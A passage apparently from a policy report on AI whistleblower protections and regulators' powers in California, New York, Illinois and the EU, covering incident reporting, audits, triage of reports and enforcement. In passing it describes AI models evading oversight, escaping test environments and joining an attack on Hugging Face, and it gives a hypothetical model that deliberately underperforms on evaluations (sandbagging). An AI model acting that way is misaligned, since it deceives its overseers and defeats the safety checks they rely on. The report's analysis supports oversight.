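A wider duty to disclose would close part of this gap without any change to whistleblower law. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. If Congress passed it, a company that didn't disclose the hidden tool might be breaking federal law, and its employees could then report that as a violation. Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, counts incident reporting among several bipartisan proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by late November 2026.

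### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including its definitions and thresholds, so their laws would not cover the bank example either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The details below come from the amending bill that Assembly member Alex Bores introduced in January, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

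| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
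| Highest fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The shorter deadline matters to an employee because a company's failure to report becomes a violation 12 days sooner. The starting point may matter as much. In California, the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so managers who are still investigating can argue that they have not yet discovered one. In the other two states, the period can begin once the company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. An employee who has seen the internal messages may be able to show when the company had learned enough.

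The bill also authorises New York's new office to consider further requirements to report or publish information, for example about what happened after an incident. Employees could then report companies that failed to meet any requirements the office added. The office can also receive incident reports from members of the public, which gives insiders a named place to go. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts contained outside audits and whistleblower protections and that the final act omits both, so whistleblowers have to rely on the state's general labour law.

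### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

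Audits could replace insiders for routine checks. An auditor can compare the framework with the company's records and find that a promised review never took place, without any employee having to risk her job. Audits also happen every year, whether or not anyone is worried enough to complain.

Checks on less routine matters will still depend on employees. The required audit covers the part of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report incidents is in a separate part, which the auditor does not have to check. An auditor might find a concealed incident while examining how the company follows its own framework. But managers who hid an incident from the state are unlikely to volunteer it to the auditor, and the auditor may not know what to request.

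An employee could help with that, but the Act does not clearly protect her if she does. Its whistleblower section covers reports to Illinois's emergency management agency, the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to the auditor. Employees who talk to the auditor may have some protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place.

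The auditor's findings also reach the state in reduced form. The company may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the company must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. An employee who had read the unredacted report could tell the Attorney General what the company had removed and whether its stated reason was genuine.

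An employee who made a report under the Illinois law would be relying on a carelessly drafted promise of confidentiality. The Illinois General Assembly exempted "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from the state's freedom of information law, but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20, and section 30 covers other matters. A court would probably correct the mistake, but her lawyer would still have to mention it.

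### Auditors and embedded evaluators in California

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text does not require developers to engage these auditors, and the office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Each designated auditor must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, but the report covers the auditor's own methods, funding and governance, not its findings about particular companies.

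Its companion, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone may report an auditor's misconduct through the register, and a registered auditor may not retaliate against its own staff for certain kinds of whistleblowing. This gives some protection to the evaluators whom SB 53 left out. However, the ban applies to the auditor as an employer, and nothing in the digest would stop a developer from dropping an audit firm that had complained about it to the state.

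The Legislature also loosened the rules on auditors' independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes for a better-paid job at the developer next year has a reason to be lenient.

For now the two laws mostly prepare for audits that California may require later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". Until the state requires audits, the laws do not replace insiders or give them anyone new to report a developer to.

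In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Because these evaluators would work alongside staff, they could notice things that are never written down, depending on their access. An employee could also raise a worry with them in conversation long before she was ready to write to a government office.

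Embedded evaluators would also have many of the problems of insiders. They would depend on the company for access, they would probably be bound to secrecy, and SB 53 would not protect them if they went to the state. Outside evaluators can also need a developer's help. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not suggest that METR softened its findings, but an investigation on that scale is hard to repeat if the company refuses to help.

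The September pledges are voluntary, so breaking one is not in itself a violation, but it could become one under SB 53. A large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the company must then follow the framework. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that embedded evaluators may see all its internal safety tests, and then withheld some, any employee could report the breach to the Attorney General. Anthropic could end the obligation only by changing the framework and publishing its reasons.

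### Evidence that few people see

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and co-authors, argues that laws like SB 53 are valuable largely for the evidence they will produce. The idea goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which called it "trust but verify" in 2025. Legislators who don't yet know which rules would work can require disclosure first and write the rules later, with better information. If most reported incidents turned out to involve faulty test environments, for example, the state could regulate those and leave other practices alone. The Carnegie report explains how to make this approach work but doesn't test whether it does. Its contributors also have ties to the field. Since finishing their part, one writer has joined OES and another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

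Under this approach, companies supply most of the evidence, so those that report the least will look the safest. Legislators who took the record at face value might conclude that incidents were rare and that no further rules were needed. Employees' reports of missing or misleading disclosures would help legislators judge how far to trust the record.

A more serious objection is that very few people will see the evidence. Under SB 53, the California Public Records Act does not cover incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, or reports from covered employees. The Legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but a less convincing one for withholding the company's name or the fact that an incident occurred.

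OES and the Attorney General may, but don't have to, forward incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Other developers and independent researchers are not on the list of recipients. A company whose test environment has the same flaw as a competitor's might therefore still be using it months after the state learned of the problem.

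The Act's main provision for openness is a pair of annual summaries. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. Both summaries go to the Legislature and the Governor. The Act does not expressly require either office to publish its summary, but it does not exempt the summaries from the public records law, so a journalist could presumably obtain a copy.

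These summaries may not contain much. Only a handful of companies are subject to the Act, so the summaries might have to omit nearly every detail to keep readers from guessing which one had an incident. The Attorney General's summary is also required to count only reports that covered employees make under SB 53. If a server engineer reveals under section 1102.5 that her company hid an incident, the summary can leave her report out. And if the first summary shows no employee reports, nobody outside the Attorney General's office could tell whether employees had nothing to report or didn't trust the state enough to report it.

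## How an agency receives and sorts a report

Officials who receive a report must determine whether it is credible, how urgent it is and whether they have jurisdiction over it. Agencies call this triage. A good report can fail during triage without anyone deciding to reject it, for instance because it went to the wrong office or nobody there understood it.

The EU AI Office has the most detailed procedure of the offices that take reports from AI workers. It opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025 and set itself deadlines for replying. California relies mainly on its Attorney General, whose telephone hotline is much older than SB 53. New York's Attorney General publicly asked AI workers for information in September 2026.

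### Receipt and acknowledgement

The AI Office's tool combines a web form with a secure inbox. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among those who may use it, if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Officials can send them follow-up questions through the inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

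Three staff members receive all reports sent through the EU AI Office's channel, and they need a whistleblower's consent before giving third parties information that identifies her, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which helps AI insiders find lawyers, gave some advice on the channel's policies and welcomed the result, but acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice. People outside the EU may also use the channel, so the engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office as well as to California's Attorney General.

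The AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days. The confirmation gives the whistleblower a dated record, which could help if her employer later punishes her and disputes when she reported. If she reports anonymously, she has to return to an online inbox to read messages from officials, who may have no other way to reach her if she loses her login details or is too frightened to check.

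A whistleblower in California could phone the Attorney General's hotline. Employers must display the number at work, and a model notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations states that the Attorney General will refer calls to the appropriate authority. *Dropping a Dime in California* (2010), a post on a corporate-law blog, reported that callers heard a recorded message encouraging employees to notify an appropriate government agency. The service may well have changed since then, but if it has not, it is a poor way to receive an urgent and complicated warning.

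California's hotline statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires officials to keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential, but only during the initial review of a call. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore slightly too harsh on the hotline when it criticises California's external channels for having no requirements on anonymity or confidentiality. Still, the statute does not guarantee that a caller can stay anonymous. She could withhold her name, but then officials could not call her back with questions.

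New York's portal accepts anonymous complaints. Attorney General Letitia James publicised it on 17 September 2026, inviting reports of "unsafe and illegal conduct that may put New Yorkers at risk", according to Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*. Her appeal did not name any company or investigation (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). A legal commentary, Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, warned companies that their employees' concerns might now reach her office whether or not they were well-founded. Her staff will have to separate the well-founded reports from the unfounded ones.

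### Whether the agency has jurisdiction

The AI Office has given itself fourteen working days to tell a whistleblower whether it is competent to handle her case. The answer depends partly on which form she used. PPC Land, a marketing news site, compared the AI Office's three routes for reporting breaches of the AI Act:

- The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and is the only route that allows anonymity.
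- The general complaint form is open to anyone, but covers only AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, such as those built into the largest online platforms.
- The channel for downstream providers is for companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model and want to complain about that company.

An employee could easily choose the wrong route. Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act contain the main duties of model providers, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page excludes breaches of those articles from the general form. An employee who used that form to report that her company had skipped a safety assessment would have to give her name and contact details, and would then learn that her complaint was out of scope. A careful reader would avoid this mistake, because the page directs eligible insiders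 to the anonymous tool. A researcher who noticed the same breach but had no professional connection to a provider would apparently not be eligible for any of the three routes.

The whistleblower tool also accepts reports that the AI Office cannot act on. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information about possible breaches of the AI Act and about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. The AI Office can therefore receive a report of a danger that falls under no rule it enforces. It then refers the whistleblower to a national authority, if one is responsible.

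California has a harder problem because SB 53 protects reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, and there may be no authority responsible for acting on them. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

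### Two offices in California

Under California's SB 53, covered employees send warnings to the Attorney General, while companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The portal for incident reports is within the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also use the portal, but only to report critical safety incidents. They have to give the date of the incident, so the form does not suit warnings about incidents that haven't happened yet.

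California law requires OES to review incident reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. Some discretion is reasonable, because a form open to everyone is likely to attract many complaints unrelated to critical safety incidents. But an employee who uses the public form to reveal that her company has hidden an incident cannot be sure that anyone will review her report, so she would do better to tell the Attorney General.

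The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*. A call about unpaid wages has an obvious destination, the state's Labor Commissioner. For a call about a dangerous model, the nearest equivalent is probably OES. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to forward covered employees' reports to OES but does not require OES to review them. A report can therefore go no further than the referral, with each office assuming that the other is handling it.

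The division also separates evidence that an investigator would want to compare. Suppose an employee warns the Attorney General that her company is letting an unsafe model run its internal systems. OES may hold the company's summary of the risks from internal use, which would show whether the company has told the state about the problem. But SB 53 requires OES to restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and does not list them among the documents the two offices may forward. The Attorney General could perhaps get the summary another way, but someone on his staff would have to think to ask for it.

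New York will divide the work similarly from January 2027, when a new office in the Department of Financial Services starts receiving incident reports and the Attorney General starts enforcing the law, according to IRMI. Insiders who respond to Attorney General James's appeal write directly to her office, so their reports need one fewer referral. Her staff will still need the new office's records to check whether a company has reported an incident.

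### Judging credibility and questioning the source

An agency has to judge whether a whistleblower's report is likely to be true and whether anyone could prove it. Her motives do not settle this, since an employee with a grudge against her manager may still be right. The legal test of reasonable belief does not settle it either, because it is used only to decide whether she deserves protection.

Documents make this judgement easier because an official can check an internal message or a test log without having to trust the person who sent it. Officials can also compare a report with what the company has published. If an employee claims that the company skipped a review it had promised in its safety framework, officials can at least confirm that the company made the promise.

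Asking the company about a report can be a quick way to settle the matter, but it warns managers that somebody has talked and gives them time to prepare an explanation. It may also reveal who talked. If only six people saw a test result, asking about it narrows the search to those six, even if the official names no one. The AI Office's rule on consent covers information that identifies the whistleblower, so its staff have to recognise that technical details can do this too.

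Questioning the whistleblower carries a similar risk. To assess her claim, an official may need to know when the test took place, who was in the room and how she obtained the log. Each answer makes the report more credible and the whistleblower easier to identify. She may stop replying to avoid being identified, and the official may wrongly conclude that she invented the story. A two-way inbox lets officials explain why they need a detail and ask whether she can supply it safely.

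### Understanding a technical report

Suppose a tester reports that a new model scores much lower on hacking tests when it is told in its instructions that the results will decide whether the company releases it. A specialist would suspect that the model was deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, and that the company's safety results were therefore unreliable. She would ask how often the testers had repeated the experiment and whether other changes to the instructions had the same effect. A general investigator might instead find the report reassuring, since a model that is worse at hacking sounds safer.

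She would also ask which score the company published. If managers knew about the higher score and reported only the lower one, they might have made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. The tester's report of a danger would then contain evidence of a violation, and the Attorney General would have a clear reason to investigate. An investigator who did not understand the test could miss the possible violation and close the file for lack of jurisdiction.

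Most government bodies do not have the expertise to evaluate advanced AI systems without information from insiders, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill. The committee used this to argue for protecting whistleblowers, but the lack of expertise also makes it harder for those bodies to use whistleblowers' reports.

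SB 53 did little to remedy this. The Act provides no funding and does not require either the Attorney General or OES to hire technical staff, although both can do so from their ordinary budgets. The Institute for Law & AI urges both offices to obtain specialist help and work closely together. OES has made at least one relevant appointment, Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report before joining the office. In that report, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage information about AI incidents among the early choices California faces in implementing the law.

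The AI Office is better placed because it deals only with AI. On the day the Office's reporting tool opened, AIWI, which had advised on it, described the channel as staffed by experts. That does not establish that the three people who receive reports can interpret a model evaluation themselves. They may not need to if they can quickly consult a colleague who can, but the strict limits on who sees a report could make that harder, since each extra reader might reveal the source.

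New York is building its expertise after asking for reports. James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026, two months after her appeal to AI workers. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and her office was still looking for attorneys to staff it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The sandbagging report would need an engineer or a scientist as well as attorneys.

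People with the expertise to assess AI safety reports are expensive to hire. According to a 2024 Washington Post article quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, nearly 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates go into private industry, up from 21 per cent two decades earlier. An agency could rely on outside experts for the occasional difficult report, but it would have to check their independence, because many of the people best able to assess a frontier model have worked for one of the developers or hope to.

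### Opening a case and replying to the whistleblower

A report that passes these checks still competes with an official's other work for attention. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the ASSET Unit's priorities. Complaints about scams come from people who have already lost money, whereas a warning about a model's future behaviour has no victims yet. If an official sets the warning aside, the person who sent it may be the only one to object.

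An agency's decision to open a case also depends on what action it could take at the end. But neither SB 53 nor the hotline statute requires California's Attorney General to investigate an employee's report. The AI Office's deadlines apply only to its replies, so it could meet all of them without opening a case.

Under those deadlines, a whistleblower should hear what the AI Office has done about her report within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Three months may be reasonable for investigating a company's records, but if an employee warns about a test planned for next week, even the seven working days allowed for acknowledging her report are too long, unless somebody notices the date and moves it to the front of the queue. Pingen mentions no separate deadline for urgent reports.

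SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to reply to a whistleblower, but large developers must send monthly updates to people who use their internal process. An employee who takes her concern outside the company may therefore hear less about it than if she had reported it internally. If she hears nothing for months, she cannot tell whether officials are working on her report or have forgotten it.

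### How many reports agencies receive

The European Commission's page on the whistleblower tool gives no figures for reports received or their outcomes. *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a blog post from AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, found no published statistics for the tool as of early 2026. For comparison, it cites 20 reports in 2024 to the Commission's digital markets tool and about 100 messages a year to its older antitrust tool. This is a weak source, but if the numbers are roughly right, three people could carefully read every report sent to an AI tool with similar volume. California's first annual summaries are not due until 2027.

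The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards to whistleblowers, received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its annual report. More than 14,000 came from just two people. In the same year it awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. The SEC's staff can't investigate that many tips in depth, so they have to discard most of them after a fairly brief look.

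Dividing 47 by 25,000 gives about 0.2 per cent, but this is not the tips' success rate. Cases take a long time, so most awards are for tips from earlier years. The SEC pays only when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties, so a tip that leads to a smaller fine, or prompts a company to correct its accounts, earns nothing. The total number of tips is also a poor denominator, because leaving out the two prolific senders would more than double the rate without any change in the SEC's work. An award also doesn't prove that the SEC would have missed the wrongdoing without the tip.

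## What an agency has the power to do about a report

An official who believes a report still needs the legal power to act on it. Agencies differ in how strong their powers are and in what conditions must be met before they can use them. California's Attorney General can ask a court to fine a developer only if the developer has broken a law. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models, doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing to test an unreleased model, but it does need the developer's agreement.

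### From filing a report to stopping a release

Most of what an agency could do about a warning falls under eight powers, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. The example is again the engineer who expects a model to break out of its test environment.

1. Read the report and file it. The agency now knows about the flaw, but nothing changes for the company.
2. Refer it to another body. This helps only if that body has a power the first one lacks.
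3. Publish a warning. Other developers can then check their own test environments, and the company comes under public pressure. Publishing too early could also show an attacker where the flaw is, or expose the engineer.
4. Demand documents, such as the test plans and the messages in which managers discussed the flaw.
5. Inspect or test the model, so that officials need not rely on the company's account of it.
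6. Fine the company.
7. Ask a court to order the company to do something or to stop.
8. Stop the release or the test directly, without having to win a lawsuit first.

The order is approximate. A large company may fear publication of an embarrassing message more than a $1 million fine. The stronger powers tend to depend on the middle ones, because an agency that cannot obtain documents will struggle to prove its case to a judge.

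The table shows what six bodies could do about a frontier model under the law as of late 2026. The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

| | OES | California Attorney General | CAISI | FTC | SEC | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, file and refer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish | Anonymised yearly summary | Anonymised yearly summary, and any lawsuit | Its own test findings | Complaints and orders | Complaints and orders | Yes, except confidential material |
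| Demand documents | No | Yes, to look into a possible violation | No | Yes, to look into a possible violation | Yes, to look into a possible violation | Yes |
| Test an unreleased model | No | No routine power | If the developer agrees | No routine power | No | Disputed |
| Fine | No | Through a court, up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | No | Mainly for breaking a rule or an earlier order | Yes, for securities violations | Yes, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
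| Seek a court order | No | Yes | No | Yes, against unfair or deceptive conduct | Yes, against securities violations | Can require corrective measures itself |
| Stop a release | No | Only through a court | No | Only through a court | No | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Lawful dangers in California

California's SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the state's Office of Emergency Services, its Attorney General or any federal body has clear authority to act on such a warning.

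OES cannot demand a document or delay a test. A company might well listen to an OES official who called with a concern, but it would be free to ignore her.

The Attorney General can do more than the argument suggests, because he can investigate a company on weaker grounds than he would need to sue it. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that the FTC could demand information just to assure itself that nobody was breaking the law, and California's courts have given the state's own investigators similar latitude. If the engineer describes a flaw in the test environment without alleging a violation, the Attorney General could still demand the records that would show whether the company followed its safety framework. The demand alone might persuade the company to fix the flaw. His office is also willing to sue, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows. But if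 the records show that the company kept all its promises, he has to drop the matter or find another law that the company may have broken.

### How far general law fills the gap

The most obvious laws for an agency to use are those against deceiving the public. Merken and Scarcella explain that the FTC's power over misleading safety claims also covers concealing known security weaknesses, and California has similar laws. An insider is an ideal witness in such a case because she may know that managers had read the bad test results before they praised the model's safety. However, these laws don't address the danger itself. A developer that openly admits its new model might escape has deceived nobody, and one that has made a false claim could correct it and continue the test.

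The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against Wyndham, a hotel group whose poor security had allowed hackers to steal customers' data. Testing a model that can hack in a poorly secured environment is a comparable failure, and the FTC could act before any injury occurred if one was likely.

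The Institute is right that no federal body has established jurisdiction, but the FTC could try to establish it. It would have to persuade a court that the likely victims count as consumers, which is doubtful if they are companies such as Hugging Face. It would also have to order a precise remedy. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to make its data security reasonable without specifying how.

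Securities law protects investors. The rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents applies to publicly traded companies, but the ban on fraud also covers private companies that sell shares. The SEC could therefore act if a developer raised money while hiding that its most valuable model kept escaping. It could penalise the company and make it correct what it told investors, but it has no power to decide whether the model is safe to run. Investors may also lose little even when a model puts everybody else in serious danger.

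Public nuisance law is the closest thing to a general law against danger. In California it covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of a considerable number of people, and the Attorney General can ask a court to end such conduct even if no statute forbids it. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld its use against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. The case depended on what the companies had known, and an insider can reveal that kind of information.

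The lead paint case also shows how slow this route can be. Local governments sued in 2000, decades after the companies had promoted the paint, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been less receptive, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance to a drug company's marketing of opioids. A judge can in principle forbid a nuisance before it begins, but would want strong evidence that harm was coming, and a disputed forecast about a new model might not be enough.

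Merken and Scarcella write that once a model has done something that would be a crime, federal prosecutors could also use existing fraud and hacking statutes and argue that the developer knowingly or recklessly allowed it. An earlier warning from an employee that managers read and ignored would be good evidence of recklessness.

General law is therefore most useful when a company has lied or the harm has already happened. The Institute's argument still holds for an honest company that breaks no rule but is about to run a dangerous test, unless a court accepts a new use of unfairness or nuisance law.

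### The AI Office's powers

In the European Union, leaving a serious risk unaddressed can itself break the law, because providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks. An official who learns of such a risk does not need to show that the provider lied or that anyone was harmed. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it may demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a provider to correct faults or reduce risks. In serious cases it may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can fine a provider that refuses this request or withholds information or access.

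The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53, however large the company.

The AI Office also has better access to expertise than most recipients. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who will support the testing of models. With their help, the Office could check a whistleblower's claim by rerunning the experiment on the model. No American body in the table can rerun an experiment on a private model without the developer's consent or a court's help.

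The Commission's power under the AI Act has two important limits. First, models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Second, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

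That position would be of little use to the engineer if she wrote to the AI Office a week before the test, because the Office would have no rule to enforce until the model had escaped. The Office could still ask the company about its precautions, and the company might answer, but on the official's reading the Office could not order a delay. The companies may contest even this reading in court, because whether the law applies would depend on how an experiment turns out.

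### What the AI Office has used so far

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a provider discuss how the provider is meeting its duties. The Office stated this preference in an FAQ that Wilson Sonsini cites, and said that the dialogues would continue after August and might intensify. If a dialogue does not settle its concerns, the Office may turn to its formal powers.

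Dialogue is a sensible way to deal with a company that has misunderstood a new law. Engineers may also explain a problem more candidly in a meeting than the company's lawyers would in a formal reply. But it gives a reluctant company time, and an official who relies on the company's cooperation may hesitate to confront it with an employee's allegations.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent providers its first formal requests, each headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, thought the requests were less simple than the heading suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*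 called the requests the first use of the new powers and reported that the questions also covered copyright.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor their models in use. The security questions were about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to a Euronews report that Constantin relays but had not verified, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

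On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. Officials had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An employee with access to the incident log could have told the Commission within minutes how many incidents there had been.

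Several news reports described these steps as an investigation. But Virkkunen, when asked what might follow, said that the first actions are always requests for information and that opening investigations is also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December the Office had publicly used only the weakest of its formal powers and had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a restriction on any model or a fine.

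An open letter summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged European leaders to go beyond the Office's information requests and use its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories included three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. But four months is a short time in which to judge a new regulator, and an early fine based on weak evidence might be overturned on appeal.

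The Commission is preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine each time the AI Office took one of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years. This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by delaying, but a whistleblower could wait most of a decade for the fine.

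### Bills for a federal supervisor

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but members of Congress have proposed several. They disagree about which department should do the work and about how dangerous a model must be before the government may intervene.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced an early version in September 2025. His bill would have the Energy Department run a mandatory testing programme for the most powerful models and would fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

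In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a risk board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, says the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its ability, as it is or after modification, to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Having the weights would give officials their own evidence to compare with a whistleblower's. But a duty that begins shortly before release would probably miss a model that a company was testing or using only internally.

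The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would also cover internal use. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could follow a preliminary determination. According to PolicyRisk, breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach could bring up to ten years in prison.

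Emergency orders are familiar from other industries, and this one would let the engineer warn an agency that could stop the test. She would still have to describe a catastrophe, because the bill uses nearly the same threshold as SB 53, and the risk would also have to be imminent. The Secretary could not use the power against a model that seemed likely to break into one company's systems and do moderate damage.

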